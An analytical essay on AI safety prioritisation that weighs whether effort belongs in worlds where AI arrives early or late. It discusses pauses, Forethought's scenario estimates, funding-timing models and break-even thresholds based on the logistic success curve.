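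A short delay has no such advantage. Suppose the chance of survival is 2% if AI arrives in 2028 and 40% if it arrives in 2034, with the log-odds rising steadily in between. The first year of delay then raises the chance from 2% to 3.5%, and the sixth raises it from 27% to 40%. One extra year therefore adds little in a doomed world. Campaigners who believe premise 1 need a delay of many years, or at least a short one that makes a longer one more likely.

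The added time also has to be put to use. Benson-Tilsen considers a pause a top priority, but he argues that it is wasted if nobody is working on a project that would make the world safe. He adds that if a single slow project would do that, finishing it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

Delay can give even slow research some value in an early world. A six-year project is useless if AI arrives in three years. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a delay that lets the project finish and raises the chance of survival to 40%. If the project then doubles the odds of survival, it adds 17 percentage points, for an expected gain of 1.7 points. That is almost as much as the 1.9 points gained by doubling the odds immediately, when the chance of survival is 2%. Quick work still does better overall if it remains useful after the delay, because it then helps whether or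 not the delay happens.

A delay by one company or country could also let a more reckless rival take the lead. Suppose the chance of survival is 30%, and a year's delay by the leader would raise it to 43% if no rival overtakes it. If there is a 40% chance that a rival does overtake, and survival then falls to 15%, the overall chance of survival is only about 32%, so the risk of losing the lead removes most of the benefit of the delay. People who think the leader has only a 2% chance of a good outcome would lose much less if a rival overtook it.

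### The pauses of 2026

Companies slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026, but for weeks rather than years. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on August 28. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. The company released Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model came from OpenAI's largest training run to date.

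Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. It also stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of those models, and briefly its own, until it had improved its precautions. By the end of August, most of the training and the evaluations had resumed. An earlier month-long freeze, in April, had applied only to changes in the training tasks.

Even if the entire field had stopped for two weeks, the steady path from 2% to 40% would imply a gain of only 0.04 percentage points. These pauses helped mainly because staff made repairs during them, so they are better evidence for using known methods than for delay. They do show that a company will stop valuable work at short notice if it is frightened enough.

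Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for greater coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic then said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly, but not to halt training. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating among companies in democratic countries and eventually seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He said that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general idea.

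There are good reasons to doubt that this will become a long delay. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Trump's refusal removed the most obvious source of enforcement. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development, which makes the international step look even harder.

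By the end of November, the argument had moved to how much time is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary steps to follow them. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race.

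Amodei and Lifland could disagree this much even if they agreed on how quickly extra time improves the odds. At the rate assumed above, two more years would raise a 70% chance of survival to 88%, but a 2% chance only to 6%. An optimist can therefore be satisfied with a slowdown that a pessimist finds almost useless. These percentages are illustrative, not Amodei's or Lifland's own estimates.

### Doomed for one kind of work, open to another

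Whether a world counts as doomed depends on what extra effort is feasible, and that depends on who is making it. If AI arrives in 2028, Benson-Tilsen's genetic engineering can't change the outcome unless somebody delays AI by decades. A theorist whose work needs six years may have almost no chance of changing it either. An engineer who can fix a company's training tasks next month might still help a great deal if alignment is not too hard. For a diplomat with some chance of securing a long international pause, this could be the most important world to work on, even if its prospects are poor without the pause.

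So premise 2 is often true of adding another researcher to a slow project, but much less reliable for work that spreads existing precautions, makes AI research trustworthy or gains many years. A low baseline chance of survival gives the theorist, but not the diplomat, a reason to plan for later dates. The engineer first needs to know whether the chance is low because the problem is too hard or because companies have neglected precautions they could already take.

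## Published judgements of which arrival dates offer the most leverage

No single date can be right for everyone who works on AI safety if a theorist, an engineer and a diplomat should plan for different ones. Several writers have still tried to say which dates offer the most leverage, by comparing scenarios, weighing considerations or modelling how fast to spend money. None had data on how much effort changes the chance of survival if AI arrives on a given date, so each had to assume an answer or rely on judgement.

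### Forethought's three scenarios

The most detailed published judgement is in a January 2026 note that Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote for Forethought. Its scenarios differ in when AI research is fully automated (by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045) and in who is likely to lead.

In the 2027 scenario, the developer is very likely to be one of today's leading American companies, and capabilities rise fast enough that one company or government might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. By 2035, China has a substantial chance of being ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips, and by 2045 it is about as likely to lead as the United States. Takeoff is probably slower by then, so people would have time to use large amounts of roughly human-level AI labour before much stronger AI exists.

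Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways of doing good. Let p be the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and v the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. They measure v on a scale where a future after takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then p × v, and people can raise either factor:

- Work against takeover is worth v × (the increase in p).
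- Work on improving futures without takeover is worth p × (the increase in v). Examples include preventing AI-assisted coups and helping societies reason well.

According to the doomed-worlds objection, the increase in p, the probability of survival, is tiny in short-timeline worlds. Forethought's numerical estimates are instead of v, the value of surviving. They still matter for the comparison, because an extra percentage point of survival probability is worth more in a world where survival would lead to a better future.

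### The value of surviving, factor by factor

Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value lies in reaching a near-best future, and that any of four kinds of failure in the next century would make such a future very unlikely. They each estimated the chance of avoiding each kind of failure for every arrival date. Each estimate is conditional on there having been no AI takeover and none of the failures in the rows above it.

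| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
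| Published product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Taylor's figures for this row can be reconstructed from her stated reasoning. In the 2027 scenario, she gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage and thinks about half of such cases would lead to extreme concentration. She gives the United States an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup in that case. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2045, she gives China 50% and the United States 35%, with a coup risk of only 7%. The same calculation gives about 27%, close to the 25% she uses. The total risk is similar in both scenarios, but about four-fifths of it comes from an American coup in 2027, while about nine-tenths comes from China in 2045.

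The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. A longer wait adds years in which one could happen but also gives more time to prepare. This row hardly affects the result.

Values are good enough if people who reflected well on them would reach a near-best future. MacAskill's figures are much lower than Taylor's, partly because he gives some weight to the possibility that only people already sympathetic to utilitarianism have good enough values. Utilitarianism is roughly the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. Taylor worries that people in a hurried transition would lock in values that are not quite right.

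The last row covers what could still go wrong. People might fix their values too early, suppress important ideas, or fail at aggregation, the process of combining different groups' values through trade and compromise so that each can get most of what it wants. Taylor thinks AI is more likely to distort people's values on long timelines. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about this factor.

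A fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future if all of this goes well, might also vary with the arrival date. Neither author had a strong opinion about how, so they set this factor to 1 throughout.

For 2027, Taylor's calculation is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. The same steps give 0.27 for 2035, which is 1.29 times as much. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.29 points in the 2027 world, or by 1.54 points on MacAskill's figures. Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157 rather than the published 0.14. This makes her figure for 2035 75% higher than for 2045 instead of 93%, but doesn't change the ranking.

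Forethought names the concentration of power as the main reason for the lower value of short timelines, but the row with that name explains little of the gap. The estimate in that row rises by 5% between 2027 and 2035 on Taylor's figures and 8% on MacAskill's, while the chance of good enough values rises by 14% and 22%. Concentration of power explains more of the gap if it includes milder cases. Taylor and MacAskill both lower the values estimate partly because power might end up with, for example, 100 people, which is above the threshold for the concentration row.

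### How fragile these figures are

Taylor and MacAskill call several of their inputs illegible guesses and think some of their simplifying assumptions are too strong. Before doing the calculation, they expected longer timelines to have more valuable futures and had not fully appreciated how much more influence China might have by then. Afterwards, they thought a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank the shortest timelines first. They think the numbers matter less than the general point that the value of surviving varies with the arrival date.

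These results depend heavily on the assumption about near-best futures. Suppose a future without takeover is worth 0.2 even if it is far from the best, and a near-best future is still worth 1. Taylor's value for 2027 becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.21, or 0.37, and her value for 2035 becomes 0.42, so the advantage of 2035 falls from 29% to 13%. MacAskill's falls from 54% to 8%, because he thinks near-best futures are rare and the guaranteed 0.2 now makes up most of his total. People who think survival alone is worth a lot can therefore mostly ignore this adjustment.

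Even the original figures are small compared with the differences the success curve can produce. Suppose a project doubles the odds of avoiding takeover. If the chance of avoiding it is 2% in 2027 and 40% in 2035, the gains are 1.9 and 17.1 percentage points. Forethought's adjustment widens the later world's advantage from about 9 times to between 11 and 14 times, which wouldn't change anyone's decision. If the chances are instead 30% and 60%, the gains are 16.2 and 15 points. The earlier world's gain is then slightly larger before the adjustment, but the later world's is 20 to 43% larger after it. The value of survival can therefore decide which date to prioritize when the success curve is about equally steep at both, but it adds little when takeover is nearly certain in one world.

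### Different dates for researchers, funders and work on the future

Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years. It places the greatest leverage for direct work near the short end of that range and for funding near the long end.

Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might plausibly achieve the extra 30 to 50% of risk reduction needed to make early worlds the better target. If time is short, talent is likely to be scarcer than money, since nobody can train many new people before the critical period. Donors, by contrast, may have no useful way to spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. With more time, they can build organisations gradually. A slower takeoff might also let them pay for AI systems that do research, which would be far easier to add in large numbers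 than human researchers.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that some people would reduce risk by enough in the 2027 world, but they don't estimate the reduction. They expect fewer great opportunities on long timelines partly because risk is lower there, which limits how much anyone can reduce it. This limit corresponds to the factor 1 − p in the logistic curve's slope. They don't discuss the other factor, p, which makes the curve nearly flat when success is very unlikely. So someone who puts the chance of survival in the 2027 world at 2% can accept every figure in the table and still reject the advice that researchers should focus on short timelines.

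Forethought tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more for work on improving the future. Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare, and improvements to the future only count if humanity avoids takeover. The value of this work therefore depends on p alone, without the factor 1 − p. Such work is very valuable in a nearly safe world, where work against takeover can achieve little.

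"Playing to your outs" therefore has a different implication for someone trying to improve the future. They are right to plan for the world that survivors would probably be in, as long as the same effort improves v equally at every date. That plan was a mistake for someone trying to prevent catastrophe, because many of those worlds would survive anyway. In the earlier three-world example, the late world has 36.5% of the leverage for preventing catastrophe and 70% of the leverage for improving the future.

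The condition is doubtful, though. Forethought isn't sure whether people could raise v more on short or long timelines. By 2045 they would understand the problems better and have more resources, but they would probably have less influence over the leading AI projects. In the informal poll of risk by arrival date, the median respondent implied a 28% chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI arrives before 2030 and a 55% chance if it arrives between 2040 and 2060. On those figures, the later date loses its advantage if people can raise v only half as much then. Lifland's answers imply 40% and 50%, so a drop of one-fifth would be enough. The field is much closer to AI companies now than it is likely to be in 20 years, so the case for preferring long timelines is weak unless early arrival is much more dangerous than Lifland thought.

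### Delaney's list and the 30th percentile

Delaney doesn't separate these two kinds of work as sharply. He lists considerations on each side without weighting them, and concludes that the reasons for acting on shorter timelines seem a bit stronger.

Besides firefighting, Delaney gives three reasons for prioritizing shorter timelines. Two, neglectedness and predictability, match Cotton-Barratt's, though Delaney adds that those who take early arrival seriously now have unusual influence. The third is that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline plans is easier than the reverse, since there is time to adopt a new strategy if the timeline is long.

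One reason to focus on later arrival is that many people in the field are junior and will have more influence then. Some work, such as building a movement or negotiating certain international agreements, also takes many steps in sequence. The current US administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI, which favors preparing for arrival after it leaves office. Two other considerations are playing to your outs (planning for the scenarios in which success is possible) and the possibility that the very best futures need a slower transition. Like Forethought, Delaney notes that authoritarian countries may be more likely to lead if AI arrives late.

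He tentatively suggests focusing on 30th-percentile timelines, meaning the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. The date depends on the forecast. Kokotajlo's distribution from March gave a 28% chance of arrival before the end of January 2029, which puts the 30th percentile in early 2029. Interpolating from Ord's broader distribution puts it at about 2033. Lifland and colleagues gave at least a 35% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which puts it no later than 2027.

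Under the rule, some people therefore prepare for the dates that are least promising according to the doomed-worlds objection, and others prepare for the most promising ones. The rule doesn't depend on how likely humanity is to survive at the chosen date. Delaney's list does take this into account, since a person's overall view of the risk determines whether "firefighting" or "playing to your outs" applies. But two people with the same forecast and opposite views of the risk shouldn't both prepare for the 30th-percentile date.

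He also says that people should specialise even if they share a forecast. Those inside leading AI companies and important government offices should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. One reader suggested rating each kind of work at each range of dates, even if only as high, medium or low. This would show which projects do well at any date, and avoid looking for a single best date for people who do very different work.

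### The case that riskier worlds have more leverage

A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter is almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt, because Multiplier's newsletter article *Timelines to what?* attributes very similar arguments and matching forecasts to him. The forecasts are a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031.

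Greenblatt agrees with Ord that arrival dates are very uncertain. Like Cotton-Barratt and Delaney, he thinks short timelines are more neglected and easier to plan for, and he adds that people reason better about concrete, immediate problems. He also thinks most interventions have more leverage in riskier worlds, though this depends on his views about the level of risk and which interventions are best.

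If an intervention doubles the odds of survival, its benefit grows with the risk until the risk reaches about 59%, and then shrinks. Greenblatt's answers in the earlier poll put the risk at 53% for arrival in 2025–2030 and 41% for the following decade. Doubling the odds would add 17 percentage points to the chance of survival in the first case and 15 in the second. His claim is right on those numbers, but the extra risk adds only a modest advantage, so most of the case for short timelines has to come from neglectedness and familiarity. His claim holds at any level of risk for interventions that act as an independent layer of defence.

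In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Greenblatt also said that the safety community had focused too much on overly optimistic worlds. He said it was reasonable to concentrate on desperate worlds because they contain much of the risk. Taken alone, this repeats the firefighting argument and leaves out how much anyone can change. But Greenblatt's desperate worlds are not doomed. Even the worst of his four plans for handling misalignment left a 25% chance of avoiding takeover, where the logistic curve has three-quarters of its maximum slope. His argument gives much less support to concentrating on worlds where that chance is 2%.

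Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful and do little harm if AI arrives later, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI arrives early. Another reader doubted that the harm would be small, arguing that AI companies use the expectation of early arrival to justify staying at the forefront, and advance the technology as a result. This objection is stronger against people who build AI systems than against those who study how to monitor them.

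The counterargument Greenblatt found most sympathetic is that a large share of work should go to making futures better, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He accepted neither claim, but was very unsure. The counterargument is close to Forethought's verdict on long timelines.

### Counting decisions instead of arrival dates

Multiplier takes Greenblatt's view further by putting numbers on it. It replaces the question of when AI will reach some level of ability with the question of when people will make the decisions that matter most. Many of these could come after transformative AI arrives, when people decide how to use it. Greenblatt endorsed a rough split, which the author then adjusted for leverage:

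| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The author applies this to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make its holder 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the leverage adjustment, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work at once, at 63 (1.4 × 45) compared with 60. With the adjustment, starting at once scores 87 and the degree about 61.

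This result comes almost entirely from the multipliers. The author took them from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. If early dates had a multiplier of 1, their share would fall to 20%, and 2029–2032 would come first with 34%. Early dates lead the table only if their multiplier is above about 1.7. The author justifies the multiplier of 3 by neglectedness and how well people can foresee an early world. Neither reason reflects a very low chance of success, which could push the multiplier below 1.

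### Models of when to spend money

A donor deciding how much to spend each year is also choosing between worlds where AI arrives early and worlds where it arrives late, since money saved for the 2030s can't help if AI arrives in 2028. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice mathematically, using the same success curve as the doomed-worlds objection.

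Their model has a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns interest. Research and influence combine into one measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder tries to maximise this chance averaged over all possible arrival dates, with a small yearly discount for other disasters that would make the work useless.

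Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three sets of timelines. This table gives the approximate optimal share of the funder's capital to spend each year up to 2030. The percentages in the first column are the chances of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
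| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

At the time, they estimated that the field was spending at most 3% a year. If the problem is harder, it makes sense to spend faster when AGI is likely to come soon and slower when it is likely to come late. If the median arrival date is late, a funder facing a hard problem can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If the median is early, waiting would leave most of the money unspent when it was needed.

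They also directly considered the doomed-worlds objection, which they call a wager on long timelines. Someone making this wager expects AGI soon but saves money for a later arrival because success seems unachievable in the near term. They advise against the wager in most cases. In the example where it was worthwhile, the median arrival date was 2030 and the chance of success was only 0.1% if AGI arrived immediately. Other disasters also had to be unlikely enough that the saved money would probably still be useful.

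A poor starting chance isn't enough to justify the wager. On the formula above, the 4% world is about 64 units of preparedness from an even chance, and the 0.1% world is about 69. Despite these similar distances, the best strategy was to spend quickly in one and save in the other. The 0.1% world's curve is twice as steep, so its chance stays lower for longer and then rises faster. That example also used a lower discount rate and let research substitute more easily for influence, so the curve's shape is only part of the explanation. But the comparison supports the conclusion that premise 3 needs a steep improvement within reach as much as premise 1 needs a low starting point.

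The funder should sometimes make the reverse wager and spend quickly even with a median arrival date of 2050. This can be the case if research can't replace influence and influence either fades quickly or becomes much more expensive. A donor might then need to buy influence now, regardless of how likely early arrival is. In Cook's own inputs, influence had a half-life of under three years.

The model is less damaging to the objection than it looks, because its funder controls the whole field's money. Such a funder can move a world from the flat bottom of the curve to the middle, whereas premise 2 is about the modest effect of one more person or grant. In the model, the funder's discounted chance of success was 32% with the standard budget, 9% with a tenth of it, and 67% with ten times as much. A poorer funder also did better by saving at first.

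Cook and Corlouer tell users to leave out worlds that are certain to go well or badly, since nobody can change those outcomes, and then choose a success curve. That works if the share of such worlds is the same for every arrival date. If worlds where AI arrives early are doomed more often than worlds where it arrives later, leaving them out makes early spending look better than it is.

Their other limitations are serious too. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It ignores research funded by others, which they consider its biggest weakness for people with long timelines, and gives the funder no way to delay AGI. More than half of the charitable wealth they counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after they published. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best simple schedule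 was more moderate, at about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

A second version of the model treats people, skills and trust as a stock that grows until someone uses it up. In this version, the period of greatest effort always began after the most likely arrival date. A reader in the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. The result follows from the assumption that the field's capacity grows by 40% a year at first and 20% eventually, which makes waiting attractive. With slower growth, the period of greatest effort would come earlier.

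*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder gains by changing its spending schedule when its timelines change. A funder that goes from being nearly certain of medium timelines to being nearly certain of short ones gains 40%, while a funder that makes the opposite change gains 20%. On Cook's inputs, then, planning for too late a date is worse than planning for too early a date. This would not hold in a world so nearly doomed that no spending schedule would help.

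An older model, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021), also treats all donors as a single actor, but one that can choose a spending rate only once a decade. These ten-year steps made the problem small enough for a computer to solve, though they are too coarse to help anyone choose between 2028 and 2034.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Source | Method | Dates favoured | Allows for a very low chance of survival? |
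|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, preventing takeover | Estimated value of survival; judgement about risk reduction | 2–10 years away | No |
| Forethought, improving the future | Judgement | 10 or more years away | Yes |
| Delaney | List without weights | 30th percentile of one's own forecast | In the list, but not in the rule |
| Comment on Ord's essay | Argument | Short timelines, for most people | Says the conclusion depends on the risk |
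| Multiplier | Importance of decisions × leverage | Mostly before 2029 | No |
| Cook and Corlouer | Logistic model of spending | Early spending in most cases | Yes |

Some of these disagreements come from considering different types of work. Greenblatt is mainly addressing skilled people who can act now, and Forethought also advises such people to focus on the shorter timelines in its range, so their advice conflicts less than it appears to. They differ more over donors and over how much effort should go to improving the future. A researcher and a donor could both be right to choose different dates even if they agreed on the chance of survival for every arrival date.

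A disagreement about survival chances is harder to settle, because people with the same job and the same forecast can get opposite advice. Greenblatt's argument is sound for someone who thinks early arrival carries a 50% risk, but misleading for someone who puts the risk at 98%. Further work on Forethought's estimates of v would not narrow their disagreement.

The judgements also differ in whether they already include the probability of each date. Cook and Corlouer include it in their calculation, and Delaney's percentile depends on it indirectly. Forethought deliberately leaves it out, so its range of two to ten years describes leverage alone. Someone who thinks arrival within three years is very unlikely would still need to give the early part of that range less weight before acting on it.

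Several of these writers also influenced one another. Delaney and Cotton-Barratt commented on drafts of Forethought's note, Kokotajlo advised Cook and Corlouer, and Multiplier takes its arguments and its split of important decisions from Greenblatt. The shared preference for early dates in direct work is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently.

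## How poor the odds must be before effort should move

Premise 4 is that neglectedness and probability don't make up for the poor odds in short-timeline worlds. Whether this is true depends on how poor the odds are, and a short calculation gives a threshold. Its inputs are illustrative, so how the threshold changes with them is more useful than its exact value.

### The break-even condition

If one person aims at a particular world, the expected value of their work is

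q × b × p(1 − p) × v.

Here q is the world's probability, b is how much the person raises the log-odds of survival there, p is the baseline survival chance and v is the value of surviving. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic curve, which converts log-odds into probability.

Now compare an early world with a middle one. Let k be the log-odds one person adds in the early world divided by what the same person adds in the middle world. It will usually be above one, because fewer others work on early arrival. Let V be the value of surviving in the middle world divided by its value in the early world. The two options are equally good when

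p(early) × [1 − p(early)] = [q(middle) / q(early)] × [V / k] × p(middle) × [1 − p(middle)].

If the left side is larger, the person should aim at the early world.

In the three-world example, the early, middle and late worlds have probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%, and the middle world has a 40% chance of survival. Suppose one person adds five times as much log-odds of survival in the early world as in the middle one, and survival is worth the same in both. The right side is then 1.4 × 0.2 × 0.24, or 0.067. The early world's slope reaches that at a survival chance of 7.2%, so the person should aim at the early world if its chance is higher than that. At the 2% assumed earlier, the middle world is still 3.4 times as good a target. The late world doesn't affect the choice, because it has less leverage than the middle one.

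This table shows the threshold for other values of k and V. The last two columns use the ratios of about 1.3 and 1.5 that Forethought's two authors estimated for the value of surviving.

| Log-odds one person adds in the early world, relative to the middle world | Survival worth the same in both | Worth 1.3 times as much in the middle world | Worth 1.5 times as much in the middle world |
|---|---|---|---|
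| Same | never | never | never |
| 2 times | 21% | 32% | never |
| 3 times | 13% | 18% | 21% |
| 5 times | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| 10 times | 3.5% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 20 times | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

"Never" means the early world loses even at a 50% chance of survival, where its curve is steepest. With these probabilities and equal values, k must be at least 1.34 for the early world to win at any chance of survival.

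The probabilities matter about as much as k. With k still at 5, someone who gives early arrival 50% and the middle world 25% should aim at the early world if its survival chance exceeds 2.5%. If they gave early arrival only 10%, that threshold would rise to 14%. The middle world's own survival chance has a limited effect. With the original probabilities and k at 5, it can't raise the threshold above 7.6%, because the middle world's slope can't exceed 0.25.

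### How much more one person adds if AI arrives early

The value of k is the hardest input to estimate. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, it is how relevant present work is to the soon problem compared with the later one, multiplied by the ratio of total resources. His colleagues' median answers give 1.5 × 10, or 15, which would put the threshold at 2.3%. But their individual answers allow values from 0.7 to 90, and they were comparing the next two decades with the five decades after that.

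For a gap of six years, such as 2028 to 2034, the growth of the field is a better guide. If one person's contribution to the log-odds is inversely proportional to the total work done, k equals the factor by which total work grows. Forethought reports growth of 10 to 25% a year for the effective altruism community. At that rate, total work grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3.8 over six years, which gives a threshold of 25% to 10%. Multiplying by the 1.5 for relevance raises k to between 2.7 and 5.7 and lowers the threshold to between 15% and 6%. A factor of five is therefore near the top of the range these figures support.

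Some people expect the field to grow much faster. In an online exchange about academic careers in AI safety, one researcher suggested that humanity might be "screwed" on short timelines and that somewhat longer ones might be more tractable. Another replied that at the field's current pace, a world with 20 years to prepare might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as a world with five. That implies growth of about 58% a year for 15 years. At Forethought's rates, the ratio would be between 4 and 28. The second person's more considered guess was a 20-fold neglectedness penalty per decade, which is about sixfold over six years and gives a threshold of 6%.

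There are also reasons to think k is low. The first researcher thought short timelines might be less neglected than they seem, because so many people were already planning around them. And a shortage of workers helps a newcomer only if there is useful work to do. One reader of the 2022 post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, and found it so neglected that no organisation existed to take the money. Donors preparing for AI in 2027 may have a similar problem, since Forethought doubts they could spend most of their funds effectively in time. So k could be below one for a donor and well above five for an experienced engineer.

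The informal poll of risk by arrival date suggests roughly how large k must be. If we use its 2025–2030 and 2030–2040 answers as the early and middle survival chances, and keep the probabilities at 25% and 35%, effort is better spent on the early world when k exceeds about 1.4 on Lifland's answers, 1.6 on the median answers, 3 on Kokotajlo's, and 7 on those of the six most pessimistic respondents. Ordinary growth of the field is therefore probably enough to refute premise 4 for most respondents, though not for those six.

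### When lack of work is the reason for the poor odds

The table has separate inputs for neglectedness and the baseline survival chance, but the two can have the same cause. An early world may have poor odds because few people have had time to work on the problem. In that case, the shortage of people that makes the world look doomed also makes each extra person more valuable there.

Suppose the middle world receives five times as much work as the early one and the two are otherwise identical. If the success curve makes the odds of survival proportional to total work, a 40% chance in the middle world implies a 12% chance in the early one. This is above the 7% threshold, and the early world is about 1.5 times as good a target. On this curve, an extra researcher-year always adds more to the chance of survival where people have done less work. A lack of work is therefore never a reason to move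 effort away from the early world, unless early arrival is also much less likely.

The result changes if people know more precisely how much work the problem needs. If the odds grow with the square of total work, the same 40% chance in the middle world implies only a 2.6% chance in the early one. The middle world is then 2.7 times as good a target, even though the early world is five times as neglected.

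At the other extreme is a person who hardly knows how much work is needed. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* proposes a simple model for this case, in which the amount required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. After z units of work, the chance of success is

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

If the problem needs between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, then 2,000 researcher-years give a 7.5% chance of success, and each further doubling adds 7.5 points. Because each doubling adds the same amount, the factor p(1 − p) drops out of the break-even condition. With equal values and the probabilities used here, effort is better spent on the early world whenever k exceeds 1.4, however poor that world's odds.

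The model allows for doomed worlds. If people will complete only 500 researcher-years before AI arrives, they are below the lower limit, and a few more researcher-years achieve nothing. Another reader of the 2022 post gave an example of such a limit. Nobody had spent any money on a COVID-19 vaccine when the disease appeared, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of success, because neither sum could pay to distribute doses to billions of people. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance.

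But people knew roughly what a vaccination campaign costs, and nobody has comparable knowledge about alignment. The person who gave the 20-fold estimate therefore argued that the objection requires either an overconfident model of how hard alignment is or a default chance of success far below 1%. This seems right if the worlds differ only in how much work people do. The objection is stronger if they also differ in ways that lower the chance of survival without making each person more useful, such as a faster takeoff, a hostile government or research that takes more years because its steps must be done in order. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that doubling the effort on a problem usually helps by a broadly similar amount, but it makes a similar exception for problems that are impossible or that nobody has a plan to solve.

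### How optimism reverses the advice

The figures so far are based on an early world that is nearly lost and a middle one that is undecided. Suppose instead that the chance of survival is 60% in the early world, 90% in the middle one and 97% in the late one, and that each world is as likely as before.

| World | Probability | Survival chance | Share of overall risk | Share of leverage, equal neglectedness | Share of leverage, five times as much log-odds in the early world |
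|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25% | 60% | 68% | 58% | 87% |
| Middle | 35% | 90% | 24% | 31% | 9% |
| Late | 40% | 97% | 8% | 11% | 3% |

The early world now has the most leverage, even without a bonus for neglectedness, because it is the only one of the three in the middle of the curve. The other two are on the flat top, where most of the work would go into futures that were already safe.

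This is Delaney's firefighting argument with the missing factor added. He reasons that if overall risk is quite low, much of it probably comes from unusually short timelines, so the median world ending in catastrophe might be one where AI arrives at the 20th percentile of a person's timelines. The example gives a similar result. Overall risk is just under 15%, and if risk is even across the early world, half of all catastrophes happen by the 18th percentile.

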